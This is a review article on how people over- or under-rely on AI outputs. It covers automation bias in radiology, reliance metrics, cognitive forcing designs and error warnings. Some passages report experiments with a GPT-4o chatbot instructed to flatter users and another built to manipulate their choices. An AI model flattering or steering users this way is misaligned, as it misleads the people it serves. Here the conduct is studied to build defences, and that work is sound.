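# Reducing Bias in Judgments of AI, and Verifying AI Outputs and Vendor Claims

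## How people misjudge AI, and what "trust but verify" asks of them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software, draft legal documents and get medical advice.

Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the result. A reviewer checks individual outputs before anyone uses them, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis or a programmer with suggested code. An evaluator judges a whole system, or a developer's claim about it. Both can wrongly accept or reject what they are judging, and psychologists had described most of the errors involved well before chatbots existed. The experiments nearly always have people review one answer at a time. Applying the results to evaluators is often reasonable,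 but it is an extrapolation.

### The main biases

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The bias may have little to do with machines. In one experiment described in the review, doctors received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses about equally under both labels.

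The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence in one's own ability, memories of a machine's past errors and discomfort with automation among the possible causes. Aversion can lead to worse decisions. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and the model on its own 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions, prompted the model badly or stuck to their first impressions, but they did not test any of these explanations.

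Anchoring means clinging to a first impression. *Why we still miss breast cancers* defines it as a radiologist staying with an initial diagnosis after conflicting information has arrived, often because an earlier report set the expectation. An AI suggestion at the top of the screen can have the same effect. Confirmation bias means gathering and interpreting evidence selectively, so that it supports what one already thinks. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* warns that AI may encourage radiologists to confirm whatever diagnosis it suggests, though it acknowledges that direct evidence on such biases in breast imaging is limited. Language models also tend to agree with the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this reinforces existing beliefs and discourages people from investigating further.

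Readers also take fluent, confident, well-organised prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is reasonable with human writers, since a person who writes smoothly about tax law has usually studied it. But a language model writes fabricated facts in the same style as true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six nonexistent cases, all supplied by a language model. How much fluency by itself adds to automation bias is still unknown. Sánchez thinks such an effect is plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

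### How large the effect can be

Sánchez considers an experiment in breast radiology the clearest estimate of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they took to be an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it a good reputation. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group.

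| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed about equally well when the system's suggestion was correct. When it was incorrect, the least experienced readers got four in five mammograms wrong, and the most experienced got more than half wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch expresses surprise that the system swayed even highly experienced radiologists. Self-doubt may explain part of the difference between the groups. The inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out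 of ten and their own ratings a two.

Sánchez concludes that the experiment establishes susceptibility but doesn't estimate the size of the effect in routine screening, and that seems right. The researchers simulated the AI and made its suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which Sánchez puts far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The readings also didn't affect any patient's treatment. The radiologists never read the images unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. Nor does a wrong rating prove that a radiologist followed the suggestion, because the scale has several categories and the radiologist could have chosen a different wrong one. The artificial error rate might even understate the problem, since readers who see a mistake every three or four cases have more chances to grow suspicious than readers who see one in a hundred.

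A later British experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), provides the missing baseline. Ten screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This drop illustrates the second form of automation bias, in which people miss what the aid did not flag.

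The tool's false alarms did no such damage. On the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' view that people may dismiss such prompts. But both changes mean that readers raised fewer alarms with the tool than without it, which might reflect a general relaxation as much as a response to particular marks.

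Advice that is only slightly wrong can also mislead people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a Milan experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, six radiologists followed the altered version in 65 of 180 readings. When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180. The researchers call this second effect anchoring, although the word usually means sticking too closely to a first impression.

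Whether long experience protects people probably depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weakened arteries in brain scans. False AI findings lowered the share of readings marked as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. The share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers, but that result rests on only 30 readings in each condition.

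### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

Most of these experiments report what happens when the AI is wrong, but we also need to know what happens when it is right. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and is usually measured as the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct output, and is measured as the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. Both terms describe behavior rather than trust, since a person short of time may rely heavily on a system they distrust. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A reviewer can avoid underreliance by accepting everything, or overreliance by rejecting everything, without discriminating at all.

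An invented example shows why the difference matters. An AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reviewer accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, then works out the remaining ten questions alone and gets half of them right. That makes 76 plus 5, or 81 correct answers. Someone then warns the reviewer that the system makes mistakes. The reviewer becomes stricter and accepts 65 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

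| | Before the warning | After the warning | A sharper reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 65 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 19% | 5% |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 81 | 78.5 | 84 |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.90 |

The warning cut overreliance from 70% to 40%, but it also lowered final accuracy to 78.5%, below the 80% the system would have scored with no reviewer. Researchers who measured only overreliance would count the warning as a success. It led the reviewer to reject six more wrong answers, each of which gained half a correct answer on average, for a total gain of three. But it also led the reviewer to reject eleven more right answers, at a loss of half a correct answer each, for a total loss of 5.5.

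The last row of the table gives d-prime, the standard measure of discrimination in signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose that every answer gives the reviewer some impression of soundness. Right answers tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two kinds overlap, like two bell curves whose centres lie some distance apart. The reviewer accepts whatever falls above a threshold. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

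d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard bell curve. Before the warning, the calculation is z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. Afterwards, it is z(0.8125) − z(0.40) = 0.89 + 0.25 = 1.14. The reviewer has moved the threshold but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sharper reviewer in the last column rejects as many wrong answers as the warned reviewer without giving up the right ones, and accuracy rises only in that column.

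The warning would have helped a more capable reviewer. If the reviewer working alone is right with probability q, the warning gains 6q correct answers and loses 11(1 − q), so it helps once q exceeds 11/17, or about 65%. A hospital that passes every rejected suggestion to a specialist in effect raises q. This simple count also treats all errors as equal, though some are far more serious than others. The overreliance figure alone is not enough to work out any of this, so a method for improving judgment has to be tested on both how often people accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones.

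Published experiments often fall short of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Thirteen measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Both rates can misstate the AI's influence. For example, a person who would have reached the same wrong answer unaided counts as overreliant, even if the AI had no influence on them. Recording people's answers before and after they see the advice can avoid this problem. Twenty of the experiments did so, and ten analysed the answers in terms of relative reliance. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which someone started out wrong and switched to correct advice, while relative self-reliance covers cases in which someone started out right and resisted bad advice. These measures come closer to showing what the advice changed. Twenty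 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, so the radiologists are unusual in this literature.

### "Trust, but verify"

The popular advice for avoiding these two errors is "trust, but verify". The phrase translates a rhyming Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Lenin's works urge constant checking but do not contain the saying in its present form, though many writers credit him with it. It seems to have become a set phrase in 1938, when *Pravda* ran a leading article titled "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify", on how the Bolshevik Party should manage its officials.

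The proverb reached American politics through Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who met President Ronald Reagan many times between 1984 and 1987 and advised him to learn some proverbs. Reagan liked this one, and at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987 he used it to stress the treaty's extensive procedures for monitoring compliance. Mikhail Gorbachev remarked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. By 1995 the motto of the On-Site Inspection Agency, an arms-inspection body within the US defence department, was "Trust and Verify".

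Politicians have noticed the awkward logic of "trust but verify". In 2013 John Kerry, then Secretary of State, announced an agreement on Syria's chemical weapons and said that the standard was now "verify and verify". *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives grounds for a stronger complaint. Trusting something, in the sense Nguyen discusses, means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. On this account, checking is a sign that trust is missing. A climber who trusts the rope has stopped thinking about it, while a walker who tests each step across a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it.

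Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe a similar intuition in work on AI, that someone who trusts is willing to rely on another with little or no monitoring. An older tradition, which Nguyen traces to Annette Baier, holds that we can trust only people and at most rely on objects, because only people can betray us. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reject that restriction for medical AI and use an account that separates trust from reliance in a way that suits machines. *Caveat usor* (2023) places this group's approach close to Nguyen's. If they are right that people can trust an AI system, the complaint is stronger, since telling people to trust the system would mean telling them to stop monitoring it.

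The complaint is right about the word "trust", since nobody can leave an answer unquestioned and question it at the same time. But Reagan's negotiators had plainly not stopped thinking about Soviet missiles, and they were prepared to rely on the treaty as far as inspection supported it. "Trust, but verify" makes better sense as a description of this kind of reliance, which depends on the evidence. A reviewer can check a sample of answers and use the results to decide how many of the others to accept unread. An evaluator can believe a developer's claim to the extent that an outside audit supports it.

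Nguyen's account allows for this. The unquestioning attitude is a disposition that comes in degrees, and people can arrive at it by reasoning and later question it. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* goes further and defines trust as how efficiently a person relies on a system when reliance is appropriate, taking into account the effort spent on monitoring. Someone who checks a lot still trusts the system, but less.

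The psychological part of the objection still stands. Nguyen argues that people with limited attention must often stop questioning things to get by, which fairly describes how automation bias could set in. A radiologist who relaxes after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row is responding to evidence. That evidence was fairly strong, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten straight cases right less than 3% of the time. It was misleading because Dratsch and colleagues changed the error rate after the tenth case. Software updates and new kinds of questions can also change the error rate outside the laboratory, so a good early record justifies a reviewer in checking less often, but never in stopping altogether.

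## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and other forced pauses

A reviewer who reads the AI's suggestion first may never form an opinion of their own. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept AI advice, and in its most familiar form they have to answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a quick judgment, or make themselves rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead follow a general view they have formed of whether the AI is any good.

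### How a forced pause should work

A radiologist might be required to study a scan and record her diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, then decide whether to change it. Answering first should protect her from anchoring, because the suggestion can't influence her initial diagnosis. If the AI disagrees with her, she also has a reason to look again.

A clinician who must enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may enter anything to get to it, particularly if nobody scores her first answers. After seeing the advice, she may switch whenever the AI disagrees, which leaves her no better off than if she had read its answer first, or she may keep her own diagnosis because she has committed to it. The radiologists in the Milan experiment answered first, and altered advice still led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one in about a third of readings.

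A second variant delays the AI's advice, in the hope that people will form their own guess while they wait and then test the AI's reasoning against it instead of accepting it immediately. But they don't have to think about the question during the delay, and could spend the half minute looking at their phones.

In a third variant, people see the advice only if they ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts someone's first idea, so this design should make people less likely to reject advice stubbornly, as well as less likely to accept it automatically. It fails with people who ask before thinking and with overconfident people who never ask.

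Other designs show the AI's answer immediately, then require the user to answer a question about the output or work out a missing part of the explanation before moving on. These designs target the habit of taking a fluent explanation as a sign of competence. They do little about anchoring, because the user has already seen the answer. Users can also usually get past the question with a careless reply.

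Even a sincere first answer helps little if the person knows nothing about the task. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a reviewer working alone gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 56 questions, both be wrong on 6, and disagree on the other 38. Those 38 include 14 of the AI's 20 errors, so checking the disagreements is a good way to find its errors. A reviewer who is guessing will disagree with the AI on about 50 questions, which will include about 10 of its errors, no more than a random sample of 50 would.

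The reviewer still has to settle the disagreements. The AI is right in 24 of the 38, so a reviewer who always switches to the AI's answer scores 80, the same as the AI alone, and one who never switches scores 70. To beat the AI, the reviewer has to settle more than 24 of the 38 (about 63%) correctly. If the reviewer and the AI tend to get the same hard questions wrong, fewer of the AI's errors will show up as disagreements.

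### The original experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of 199 of them. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. In the remaining cases it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing something already low in carbohydrates.

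The experiment had six conditions. In one, participants had no AI help. In two ordinary designs, they immediately saw the AI's suggestion, with figures for carbohydrates saved and similarity in flavour. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the other three, the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, each under a different condition, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each block.

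| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48% on the choice of what to remove. Participants without any AI got 49% of these questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. For the whole swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance.

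Forcing also barely raised overall accuracy, and in every design people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which scored 75%. A rough calculation suggests that gains on the questions the AI got wrong were largely offset by losses on the ones it got right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised accuracy on those from 8% to 27%. Since overall accuracy rose by only one point, accuracy on the other questions must have fallen, from about 72% to about 67%. These numbers come from rounded averages with margins of error of several points, so the true loss could be larger or close to zero, but they fit the warning in the previous section's invented example.

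The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is no evidence that answering first works better than waiting for the AI's answer or having to ask for it.

On five-point scales, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust in it at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult. The claim most often quoted from this work, that participants disliked the designs that helped them most, rests on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. That could easily happen because sceptical people resist bad advice, whichever design they use.

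### Later tests

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work by giving 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through their group's forcing step, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback caught the flaw.

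One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance and the "what if" group had the highest, a statistically significant difference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the results don't show that it worked better than just clicking "Proceed".

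Their second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It exactly reversed the order of all four groups, and the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. It also reversed the result for the flawed drafts, which participants had judged less accurately in the raw figures but now appear to have judged more accurately. These reversals suggest that the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis. If they did, the adjusted analysis would favour looking for assumptions over no forcing, but if they didn't, the exercise made feedback less accurate. Until somebody settles this, the experiment can't be used as evidence for or against forcing.

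In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used pauses to slow the exchange when a person's trust in the AI was very high or very low. For each of 30 problems, participants first gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then kept or changed their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. University graduates (30 per condition) answered school science questions, and doctors (20 per condition) diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

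Trust strongly affected whether the doctors switched to the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first one. When the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they refused to switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. All of them had answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, so answering first evidently doesn't cancel out the effect of trust.

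Pauses when people's trust in the AI was high reduced overreliance. Pauses did not reduce underreliance, which isn't surprising, because extra time doesn't give a doctor who already doubts the AI a reason to trust it. When trust was low, an explanation supporting the AI's answer worked better. In practice, it is hard to tell when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted the AI after every problem, and their methods for inferring trust from behavior alone weren't accurate enough. Participants also learned the right answer each time, so they could keep adjusting their trust, which few reviewers can do at work.

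De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried leaving out part of the AI's explanation so that people would have to think through the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that showing the complete solution worked better still. Their summary suggests that people gained from the information in the explanation rather than from having to work out the missing part.

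The clearest failure comes from psychiatry. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that researchers had not explored how forcing might affect psychiatric decisions. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) have since tested three forcing interventions with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

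An earlier experiment on similar decisions suggests changing the form of the AI's advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, the bias in their decisions disappeared. Pauses later failed in a similar setting, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

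Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without any intervention, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from either of the other figures. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but it doesn't support the assumption that more effort means more protection.

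### Which people and tasks benefit

The usual explanation for these mixed results is a personality trait called need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines it as how willing a person is to do demanding mental work that nobody requires. A pause gives people time to think, and those who enjoy thinking should make more use of it.

Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure how much participants like to think, then split them at the median into a high and a low group. When the AI was wrong, forced pauses raised the share of completely correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that forced pauses mostly benefit people who already like to think, and warned that the pauses could widen the gap between the two groups.

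The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Both groups improved significantly on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the high group from 8% to 29% and the low group from 9% to 26%. A significant effect in one group but not the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. And the low group did much worse on the task as a whole, with 23% of swaps correct against 44%. They may have been less able or in more of a hurry, and a personality questionnaire can't distinguish either from a dislike of thinking. The psychiatric result does point the same way, so need for cognition probably matters to some degree, but screening reviewers for it would be a mistake.

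Whether people can do the task unaided seems at least as important. Participants in the food experiment could find the right ingredient about half the time on questions where the AI could not, so they had something to contribute once the design made them stop. They managed the whole swap unaided on only 18% of those questions, and forcing recovered less. Violence is much harder to predict than the carbohydrates in a meal, and a few more seconds of thought won't supply facts missing from a case description, which may partly explain why the pauses failed in that task. This is a guess, since no experiment has varied task difficulty while keeping the forcing design the same.

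On this reasoning, doctors who use language models should be good candidates for answering first, because they can usually produce a diagnosis unaided and have shown a tendency to over-rely on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model showed significant automation bias, though the trial did not test forcing as a remedy. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors comes closer to such a test. The doctors were right 74% of the time alone and the simulated AI was right 71% of the time, so on average they had good reason to consider their own first answers. Yet even they accepted the AI's wrong answers more often when they trusted it.

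An evaluator could use this method by running a few tests on a system and writing down a verdict before reading the developer's results. None of these experiments tested that use, and its value also depends on whether the evaluator can reach a sensible verdict independently.

### Time, annoyance and rejected good advice

A 30-second delay on each output adds an hour and forty minutes to the day of a reviewer who handles 200 of them. Answering first can take far longer. It makes sense for a diagnosis that takes a minute but very little sense for a 20-page report, since a reviewer who has to write the report first has no need of the AI. For long outputs, a reviewer could instead note the expected conclusion and the two or three facts it should rest on, then compare these with the AI's output. This keeps the part of the method that guards against anchoring, but none of the experiments above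 tested it.

Annoyance matters because people can stop using a tool that slows them down. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one researcher's view that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may put up with friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. In the food experiment, the wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 among participants high in need for cognition when the design included forcing, with no significant change among those low in it. An organisation that relies on people choosing to keep the feature on may therefore lose the users who supposedly gain most from the pauses.

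The effect may also fade with repetition. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Most of the experiments above lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether a pause still works after six months of daily use.

The loss of good advice is the easiest drawback to overlook, and it grows as the AI improves. In the rough calculation above, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects held for other systems, forcing would raise total accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would gain about one correct answer in every hundred and lose nearly five.

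That calculation treats all errors alike. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, forced pauses remain worthwhile until the AI is right about 97% of the time. A hospital might reasonably use them for a cancer diagnosis but not for the wording of an appointment letter. The thresholds come from a single experiment about food, so they aren't reliable as a general rule, but an organisation can replace them with its own figures after a short trial that records how often reviewers accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

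Buçinca and colleagues suggest using strong forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. One possible trigger is the AI's own uncertainty, though this would miss cases where the system is confident but wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's results support using the reviewer's trust in the AI as another trigger, at least where someone is willing to keep asking about it. An organisation with neither signal can still go by the stakes, and require reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's answer only when a wrong decision would be expensive or hard to undo.

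## Warnings and training about AI errors

Warnings and lessons tell people that the AI makes mistakes but leave the checking to them, unlike forced pauses, which slow people down whether or not they see a reason to check. They take little effort to provide, and they are based on the assumption that people who know an AI system can be wrong will notice when it is.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that give plausible but false answers, separates three steps in responding to a possible error. People have to suspect that an answer may be wrong, check it against another source, and let the result affect what they do. Somebody can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the experiments in the review measure what people finally did, and few measure whether they were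 suspicious, so when a warning fails it is usually hard to tell which step went wrong.

### General warnings

The best-known warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses, then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

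This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The students had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT's advice that a warning could hardly lower their opinion of it. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, switching was neither right nor wrong, so the trial measured how willing students were to take advice but not how well they spot bad advice.

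*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on flattery. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

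The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. But people who saw them were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

The banners' effects on opinion and influence differed less than it sounds, because the changes in opinion were tiny too. The two stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than they reduced perceived objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. The margins of error for both reductions in belief extend to about 0.2, so a worthwhile effect remains possible. But the experiment does rule out a large effect, which anyone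 relying on a banner to protect users would need.

### Warnings that point to the error

A warning about what might be wrong with a particular answer would be more useful than a general one that applies equally to every answer. Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, tested such warnings in a pilot where 18 people answered 18 multiple-choice questions on American history with help from a chatbot. A third of the chatbot's responses were correct, a third contained subtle errors or biased wording, and a third contained plain factual errors. One group saw no warnings, another saw the standard ChatGPT notice, and a third saw a warning written for the specific problem in the response.

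| Share of questions answered correctly | No warning | Standard warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Response subtly wrong | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Response plainly wrong | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The tailored warnings did best, but the standard notice also seems to have helped, unlike in the trial with medical students. Both results are weak evidence. The percentages match groups of six people answering six questions of each kind. If so, the tailored group beat the standard group by only three answers on the subtle errors and four on the plain ones. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test compared all three groups at once, so it doesn't establish that tailored warnings work better than the standard notice.

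A bigger difficulty is that the researchers had prepared the errors, so they knew what to warn about. One participant asked why the system didn't give the right answer if it knew enough to warn people. Outside the laboratory, an automatic checker would miss some errors and flag some correct answers, and the pilot doesn't show how people would cope with that. They might well treat an answer without a flag as safe. Similarly, the British mammography readers caught fewer of the cancers that their AI tool had failed to mark.

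A developer can also warn people about the kinds of questions a system tends to get wrong. This requires testing the system beforehand, but nobody needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people catch errors in three tasks. They consider targeted information more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is still thin.

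Knowing which kinds of questions an AI system tends to get wrong should help reviewers find more of its errors. Suppose that a system gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and that 14 of those errors are among the 30 questions that involve dates. A reviewer who has time to check 30 answers and knows only that the system makes mistakes will find about six errors by checking at random. A reviewer who knows that the errors are concentrated in the date questions can check those 30 answers and find up to 14.

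### Lessons about how AI works

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether a short lesson could help where a one-line notice might not. Estonian pupils in their last year of school spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT works, how it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. A control group read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong.

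Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious of the answers but no better at judging them. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.4 with the lesson and 0.7 without it.

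With only 36 pupils, the experiment could have missed a fall in overreliance of 25 percentage points. Its design may also have inflated the measure of underreliance. Pupils had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer before they could enter their own, and those who declined it could not choose it later. Pupils who only wanted to try the puzzle alone were therefore counted as rejecting the advice, even if they would have reached the same answer.

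Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson produced a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should have reduced overreliance as well. But overreliance did fall slightly, and the sample is too small to rule out a larger drop. Their data on timing also fit a general tendency to reject answers, since pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer answers, both wrong and right.

Short texts have worked in other experiments. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and one by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify the output did the same. In a third, by Chiang and Yin, a brief text reduced overreliance by warning that the system performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, which gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

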